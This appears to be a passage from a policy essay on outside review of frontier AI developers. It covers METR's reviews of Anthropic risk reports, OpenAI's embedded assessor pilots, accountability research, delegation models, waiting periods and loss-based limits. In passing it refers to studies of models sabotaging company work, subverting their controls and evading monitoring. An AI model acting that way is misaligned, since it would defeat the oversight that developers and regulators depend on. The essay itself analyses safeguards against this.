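METR has repeatedly reviewed Anthropic's reasoning, starting with a pilot report on the risk that models would sabotage the company's work. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR thought the exercise was a real step towards rigorous outside scrutiny, but warned that the methods used would not work against a developer trying to game the review.

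The terms of later reviews varied a good deal:

| Review | What the reviewers saw | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Research section of the February 2026 report, published in May | The report, a private supplement and answers to questions | A veto and redactions, neither of which it used |
| Misalignment section of the August report, published in October | Only the internal version of the report | A veto and redactions, neither of which it used |
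| Research section of the August report, published in November | The private report and extensive internal data | Redactions, which removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work relatively lightweight. They made minor changes after hearing from Anthropic but did not change their conclusions. In the research reviews, METR twice agreed that the risk was low but disputed part of Anthropic's case. It disputed the staff survey in May and the threshold finding in November.

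A veto can affect a review even if the company never uses it, because the reviewers know about it. The terms have since improved. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team, and that it would have no veto over publication of their risk analysis (Akinai 2026, in Japanese).

With better access, though, METR also saw more that it could not publish. It listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, and said whether its conclusions depended on redacted material. Readers can't check the hidden evidence, but they can tell how much of the conclusion rests on trust in METR, which a blacked-out passage alone wouldn't show.

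### Assessors inside OpenAI

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". Later that month, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, OpenAI published principles for their work, which included time for the company to fix problems before an assessor published them. Such a delay makes sense for a security hole, but less sense for a finding that a decision was badly reasoned, because nobody can exploit that finding.

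OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is to report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff get six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw reasoning. Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-like access. It takes no payment. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about internal models, but it will give its full findings to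 the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It will also publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, partly to study whether training gives models an incentive to subvert their controls. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain its own limitations publicly as essential, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the main limitations. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from a conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

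That last rule may discourage staff from talking, because their employer has to vouch for what they say, and staff are often the people who know why a company really made a decision. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not already approved, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. By early December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Nightingale's researchers thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

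These assessors' main advantage over people who only read reports is that they see OpenAI's models and evidence before the company finalizes its reasoning in a release document. None of them can reject a decision. The board committee that receives Transluce's findings is better placed to press for a change because the Board can reverse decisions by OpenAI's leadership.

### Whether explaining improves the decision

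A duty to explain lets reviewers expose bad arguments, but it is more useful if it also makes people reason better. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed many psychology experiments on this in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that having to justify oneself improves thinking only under fairly specific conditions. People think more self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares about accuracy and how people reached their answer.

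In a 1983 experiment by Tetlock, participants read evidence about a murder case in different orders. Those who did not have to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they read first, and so did those who learned only after reading that they would have to justify it. People who knew before reading did not show this bias. In a later experiment, Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger asked people for their views on political questions. People who knew their audience's politics shifted their views towards the audience's, people who did not know considered more sides of the question, and people who had already committed themselves mostly argued for the position they had taken.

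When a Risk Report covers models already on the market, it explains decisions already made, so on this evidence it is likely to entrench them. It helps that staff know a report is coming, but a report every three to six months is a weaker prompt than a document that someone outside the project has to read before release. The European model report is better timed, although a company could still decide first and write the justification just before release.

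METR's reviews raise a different problem. Anthropic's staff now know roughly what METR thinks of surveys, saturated tests and measures of acceleration, so they can tailor their reasons to METR's views, just as Tetlock's participants shifted towards the views of an audience they knew. The Trust could use its power over the choice of reviewers to bring in someone whose views are harder to predict. The February survey may show a similar effect inside the company, because the five staff who gave inconvenient answers had to explain them to colleagues who had said what results they did not expect. However, METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard.

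Extra effort can also make a judgment worse. Tetlock and Boettger found in 1989 that people who expected to justify their predictions gave more weight to irrelevant details, perhaps because they wanted to show that they had considered everything. Holistic determinations risk the same problem because staff can always add more evidence to a long report.

Most of these experiments put students in front of a stranger for an hour, with little at stake. An executive whose company could lose months of revenue has stronger reasons to defend a conclusion, so the benefits may be smaller in practice. A longer study by Welton Chang and colleagues, *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty* (2017), is closer to the work of assessing thresholds. More than a thousand people made forecasts for ten months. Those who were held accountable for their accuracy did better than those held accountable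 only for their method, and both groups did better than people held accountable for neither.

Companies can't answer for the accuracy of their forecasts about catastrophe, because nobody wants to wait for one to check them. They could answer for smaller forecasts, such as Anthropic's forecasts of how fast its research will speed up. Those forecasts helped Anthropic decide in November 2026 that it had met its threshold, and someone could check them a year later.

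### The cost in time

Agencies sometimes avoid making decisions because giving reasons for them takes time. *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), by Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst, describes how NHTSA, facing demanding courts, largely turned from writing safety standards to ordering recalls, which were easier to defend. An AI company that had to justify every determination at length might likewise make fewer of them.

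Full outside review is slow compared with the pace of releases. METR began its official review of the February report on 6 March and published on 8 May, nine weeks later. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 about three months after Opus 4.5. Requiring a review of that length before every release would take up most of the time between releases.

A duty to give reasons can avoid much of this delay if it applies only to decisions to go ahead. Under the European code, companies give reasons for proceeding but not for stopping. OpenAI paused work on Astra in August 2026 after a few days of tests. If it had been required to prove its case first, the risky work would have continued in the meantime. But a company that wants to release a model can start writing its reasons during training, before its staff have settled on an answer.

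## How much discretion to leave to developers

A developer usually knows more about its model than the people reviewing its reasons do, and usually wants to go further than they would. Economists have studied this kind of situation since the 1970s and call it delegation. They ask how much freedom a principal, who has the authority to decide, should leave to an agent who is better informed but wants something slightly different.

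### A limit on a biased expert

In his 1977 doctoral thesis and *On the Theory of Delegation* (1984), Bengt Holmström set out the problem of a principal who can't pay or fine an agent and can only choose which actions to allow. If the agent is always biased in the same direction, it often makes sense to let it choose freely up to a limit. Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano solved the simplest case in 1991. In *Optimal Delegation* (2008), Ricardo Alonso and Niko Matouschek worked out more generally when it is best to permit a single range of actions, and showed that it is if the two parties' aims are close enough.

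In the simplest case, the action is a number from 0 to 1. For AI, it could be how widely a developer releases a model, where 0 means no release and 1 means release without restrictions. The right level depends on facts that only the developer knows, and to the regulator every level is equally likely to be right. The developer always wants a level that is higher than the right one by a fixed amount, b. The loss is the square of the gap between the chosen level and the right one, so a gap of 0.2 produces four times the loss of a gap of 0.1.

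Under a cap at c, the developer overshoots by b until the right level reaches c − b, and beyond that it stops at the cap. Having no limit is the same as a cap at 1, because no release can go further than that. The average loss is:

b² × (c − b) + b³/3 + (1 − c)³/3

The first term covers models that the cap doesn't affect. The second covers models that the developer still releases too widely, but by less than b. The third covers models that should have been released more widely than the cap allowed. As the cap rises, the total changes at a rate of b² − (1 − c)², which is zero when c = 1 − b, so the best cap is 1 minus the bias.

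| Bias | Best cap | Loss with no limit | Loss with the best cap | Loss if the regulator fixes the level at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.072 | 0.054 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

At a bias of 0.1, the benefit of the developer's knowledge far outweighs the harm from its bias, and the cap hardly matters. At 0.3, complete freedom is only slightly better than a fixed level, and freedom under a cap is clearly better than either. From 0.5 upward, the developer would choose the cap whatever it knew, so the regulator gains nothing from its knowledge and does best to fix the level at 0.5 with no discretion.

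The same result applies to safeguards. If the developer always wants the level of protection to be b lower than it should be, the best rule is to set a minimum level of b and let the developer choose any level above it.

### What the model leaves out

The regulator in the model knows the size of the bias, but a real one has to guess. If it expects a bias of 0.1 and sets the cap at 0.9, but the true bias is 0.3, the cap is too lax and the loss is 0.063 rather than the 0.054 it could have had with the right cap. If it sets a cap of 0.7 for a developer with a bias of 0.1, the cap is too strict and the loss is 0.015 rather than 0.009. In this example, the lax mistake adds slightly more loss. The bias also isn't constant, because commercial pressure grows as a release date approaches.

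Under squared losses, releasing a model too widely is no worse than restricting it too much. If it is instead k times as bad, the best cap for a developer with bias b is 1 − b√k. With a bias of 0.1 and a k of 9, the cap is 0.7, the same as for a developer with three times the bias when the losses are equal. A regulator worried about catastrophe should therefore leave much less room than the table suggests, even to a developer it mostly trusts.

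The model also assumes that the developer knows the right answer. Anthropic and OpenAI were often unsure whether their AI systems had reached a threshold, and a regulator gains less by deferring to a company that is also unsure. But a company that can't act on what it learns has less reason to pay for good tests. This is an argument for giving developers some freedom, and the model doesn't account for it.

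The model also leaves out other developers. A company's bias toward going further than it should comes in large part from fear that a rival will. A limit on all developers could reduce that bias, which a limit on one company can't do. The model's regulator also never makes exceptions, whereas Lohmann's escape clause allows them in emergencies, with a penalty for using it.

### Principles first, rules later

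Schuett and colleagues give policymakers a way to decide how much discretion to leave developers, one requirement at a time. They first ask what the maximum level of detail in the requirement should be, and then who should specify it. A legislature can set a general duty and leave the details to a regulator or to the developer. Schuett and colleagues apply these questions to nine safety practices, including testing models, securing their weights, reporting vulnerabilities and labelling AI-generated material.

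Schuett and colleagues' advice to begin with principles and move towards rules rests on seven assumptions. Three are close to Holmström's: developers are best placed to invent safety practices, regulators have limited expertise and information, and developers' incentives do not match the public interest. In Holmström's model, the regulator would respond to this mismatch by tightening the limit on developers' discretion. Schuett and colleagues instead recommend oversight, which gives the regulator some of the developer's knowledge. They also accept that some requirements could be rules from the start, and that anyone who rejects their assumptions might reasonably want more rules.

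They were writing in 2024, just after the European Union passed the AI Act and before most of the threshold decisions that developers have since announced. Some of their assumptions look weaker now. They described many safety practices as still nascent, but after the Hugging Face breach OpenAI could state its new monitoring rule in a sentence. Regulators also have better information, at least in Europe, where the AI Office receives developers' model reports. Their assumption that risks are poorly understood and change quickly has held up well.

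Developers and legislators have not followed the sequence that Schuett and colleagues recommended. Schuett and colleagues expected requirements to become more rule-like as people learned more, but Anthropic and Google DeepMind have moved toward more flexible ones, Anthropic partly because of what it had learned. In the United States, legislators adopted flexible requirements faster than they adopted oversight, and California gave no official the power to reject an honest but badly argued assessment. By Schuett and colleagues' reasoning, a country in that position should either build up its regulators quickly or write more rules.

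### Combining rules and judgment

A threshold includes a line, the evidence used to judge whether it has been crossed, and the consequence of crossing it. A drafter can set a fixed rule for one of these and leave another to judgment. Four combinations come up repeatedly.

A fixed trigger can determine which models get scrutinized while people judge the results, as with the AI Act's compute threshold and Google DeepMind's alert scores. The drafter can set the trigger low, because a false alarm leads only to some testing. But if the company itself judges the models above the trigger, the trigger doesn't reduce its bias.

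A rule can also let officials make a requirement stricter but not looser. American bank regulators, for example, can treat an unsafe bank as if it had less capital than it does. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a similar proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wants any federal AI law to be mainly a floor that states can exceed. Amodei also wants companies that obey the law to remain liable if they fail to take reasonable care. That would add Cardozo's reasonable-care test to Holmes's fixed rules, so a developer could not excuse a careless release by showing that it had met every listed requirement.

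One-way discretion, which lets officials tighten a rule but not loosen it, suits the delegation model because a developer that always leans one way needs a limit only on that side. But since officials can't loosen a rule that turns out to be too strict, its drafter has to choose a minimum that would be tolerable in every case, which will often be too low for the dangerous ones. One-way discretion also assumes that officials are unbiased. A regulator who is blamed for disasters but never for delays may tighten too much, while the supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank, who could have acted sooner, hardly tightened at all.

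If developers must rule out that a model crosses a threshold, unclear results count against them. Suppose that tests on 100 models clear 60, show 5 to be over the threshold and leave 35 unclear. The requirement would raise the number of models that get extra safeguards from 5 to 40. This default may matter more than the threshold's precise wording. The requirement also puts the burden of proof on the party that has the evidence, as the AI Act does when a developer tries to rebut its presumption. A developer with reassuring results will want to show them, so regulators can reasonably treat a failure to share results as a sign that they are bad.

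Someone still has to decide whether the developer has made its case, and under Anthropic's old policy, Anthropic decided. Making that case also gets harder as models improve. If developers can't use tests to clear any new model, the presumption becomes a flat requirement, and a company that wrote its own policy will be tempted to change it. Anthropic accepted a flat requirement for biology but not for AI research.

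With a fixed delay, nobody has to judge what should happen once a model is covered. Anyone can check whether the developer waited long enough, and a developer that knows when the delay will end has less to lose by admitting that a model is covered. The delay also applies without proof that the model is dangerous. But someone still has to define what triggers it, and it can end without anyone having done useful work in that time.

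### A waiting period between models

Amodei proposed a delay of this kind on 30 November 2026, as one of five principles for legislation. It is meant to prevent unsupervised recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models with little or no human involvement. Lifland (2026) quotes the main terms in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. For an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve later frontier models. A qualified agency could extend this period substantially.

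Amodei argues that AI's part in AI research is a matter of degree. At one end, models write code for filtering data, as they have for years. At the other, a model would build its successor without any human understanding how. A waiting period slows the whole cycle, so nobody has to decide at what point research becomes "automated". Anthropic has rewritten its own threshold several times to answer that question.

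Lawmakers would still have to define "significantly greater". If it means greater than the company's own last model, a developer could split one large improvement into several small ones, none of them significant. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) describes a version that avoids this. For research, a company could use only models no more capable than those it had trained a set number of months earlier. This would require measuring capability, but not judging whether a particular improvement was large. elifland and romeo also describe a freeze, under which no model above a chosen capability level could do AI research.

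Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait after training each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", during which it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The company decides which models qualify and which research has that aim. Häggström (2026), who quotes the commitment in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares it to driving through fog near a cliff and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85, when the sensible thing is to stop.

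The length of the waiting period matters partly because a law could require outside testing during it, giving reviewers time that releases currently don't allow. METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report took nine weeks, which would fit within 60 to 90 days but not within 14.

Forecasters have also estimated how much these measures would slow AI development. Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, which models how quickly AI might take over AI research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) separately estimates the delay to superintelligence using the group's model.

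| Measure | Lifland's estimate (median) | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining one model | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later | Not estimated |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later | Superintelligence arrives 37 days later |
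| 60-day wait (60 to 90 days for Lifland) | About 2 months later, and about 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later |

A wait has a larger effect than its length suggests because it applies again to each new model. But it has much less effect than a pause of the same total length, because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which, as Gould and Bostock point out, is only slightly behind. The training delay has so little effect because Anthropic postponed one large run and kept its research going. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates that delay.

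The two sets of estimates agree partly because they come from the same model, and Lifland's are very uncertain. He also assumed, generously, that the wait would start in January 2027 and cover every incremental improvement. If it covered only "significantly" better models, the delay would presumably be shorter. But Anthropic delayed its training run to improve security and alignment, and six weeks of that work could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have otherwise.

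Lifland's group would rather limit computing power. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies disclose how they use their compute, that auditors check, and that capabilities research get no more than a fixed share. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the point at which AI research by AI feeds on itself, by a year. The difficulty is then in defining capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, deliberately define it too broadly, because they would rather count a harmless project as capabilities work than miss one that speeds up progress. They also want a test on which reasonable experts would largely agree even when they disagree about how useful a project is. This approach is sensible because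 companies will relabel their work if they can.

### A limit on pretraining loss

OpenAI has proposed limiting the models themselves. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, after the first stage of training and before reinforcement learning. Researchers often express it as perplexity.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Under his central proposal, quoted in Davidmanheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, developers would commit to not crossing "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. He expects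 "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote with the company, came eight days after Amodei's proposal and is nearly its reverse. Amodei's waiting period has a vague trigger and a fixed consequence, while OpenAI's loss limit would have a numerical line and a vague condition for going past it. OpenAI also puts a burden on the developer. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, quotes its second principle, which says that progress past each threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". Downes thinks this amounts to having no limits. That goes too far, but ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI has specified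 neither the first limit nor the evidence that would satisfy it. Until someone specifies both, developers keep most of their discretion.

Loss has advantages as a threshold. Developers already track it, and they have it before reinforcement learning and release. It also reflects better algorithms, which a compute threshold misses. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan also published Anthropic's own loss curve in response to OpenAI's.

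Kaplan also sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post. Loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, developers can shift it through how they train and test, and a limit would push them towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

A limit based on loss can miss capability gained through reinforcement learning. According to oaoage, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876 and scored 137, while o3 had a higher loss of about 0.902 and scored 149. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2,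 which were released almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress, most of which came from reasoning and other training after pretraining.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that open-weight models' capability scores at a fixed perplexity still rose 52 per cent as fast as the best open models' scores overall, with a 95 per cent range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same holds for the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is not sure that it does, especially once companies can improve their models only through post-training.

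Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's log-perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025 (roughly 0.156 a year, up from 0.022). At the recent rate, a developer would cross Pachocki's whole window from 0.70 to 0.68 in about seven weeks, instead of the eleven months it would have taken at the old rate. A loss limit would therefore matter much more now than it would have in 2024, but a small error in setting it could also remove most of the warning time.

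Loss is harder to compare between companies. Models read text in small pieces called tokens, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If one divides the file into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69. A rule that required developers to stop once loss fell below 0.70 would apply only to the second. Regulators could remove this difference by dividing total loss by the number of characters, but they would also need a shared set of test material, because OpenAI measures its loss on text from its own codebase.

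In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think that a third party could fairly easily build a test of perplexity. They worry more about manipulation. A model trained never to produce the letter Z would have infinite perplexity and could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick, but they might not agree on whether a new way of dividing up text, or a training goal other than predicting the next token, was manipulation or ordinary engineering. Researchers would also keep finding better methods while the limit held, so progress could jump if the limit were lifted or a company broke it.

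Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal because they think gaining time now is worthwhile and developers could improve a crude standard after adopting it. They add the condition, which Pachocki left out, that a reasonable third party judge compliance. This condition matters most for the milestone, because a developer that decided for itself when monitoring was good enough would have about as much freedom as before.

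Kaplan would add measures of overall ability, of how well a model can evade monitoring, and of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also plans to share data with OpenAI and others. More measures would close some of the gaps, but the proposal would then need a rule for when they disagree. If crossing the threshold on any one measure counted, the limit would still be a rule, just as a bank fails its capital requirements by missing any one ratio. If someone weighed the measures against each other, the decision would become a holistic judgment, and outsiders would again have to ask who was weighing them. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, would track how much of the work of building new models AI does and whether monitoring is improving. These measures are closer to the purpose of the limits but harder to quantify.

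### Whether such limits favour incumbents

These proposals come from the companies with the most to protect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic's calls for regulation have drawn accusations of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. How fair that charge is depends on how the proposed rules are designed.

Duties with a fixed cost favour large companies. If risk assessments, licensed testers and resident evaluators cost $20 million a year, they take 4 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million and 0.1 per cent of the revenue of one that earns $20 billion. Lawmakers can exempt smaller developers, as California and New York do for their heavier duties, but they may then miss a small company with a dangerous model.

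A waiting period could put the leading company at a disadvantage. If "significantly greater" means greater than the best model in the industry, only the leader has to wait, and a company with a four-month lead would lose up to three months of early use of its new model in research. If it means greater than the company's own previous model, followers have to wait too, and the companies' ranking is more likely to stay the same.

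A loss limit would let followers catch up with the leaders in pretraining but not overtake them. Companies would then compete mainly on reinforcement learning, computing power and customers, where established companies are strong. Companies could also stockpile better training methods until the limit rose, and those with the most researchers would probably stockpile the most.

In the delegation model, no developer would ask for a cap on itself, because a cap can only take away options it wants. Companies ask for common limits because their rivals would be bound too. Such requests are consistent both with wanting to be careful without giving up too much and with wanting protection from competitors. Sacrifices a company makes without a guarantee that others will follow are better evidence of its motives. OpenAI published loss figures that help its competitors see where it stands, and Anthropic's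 14-day wait binds only Anthropic, though Lifland estimates it would delay full automation of AI research by only about two weeks.
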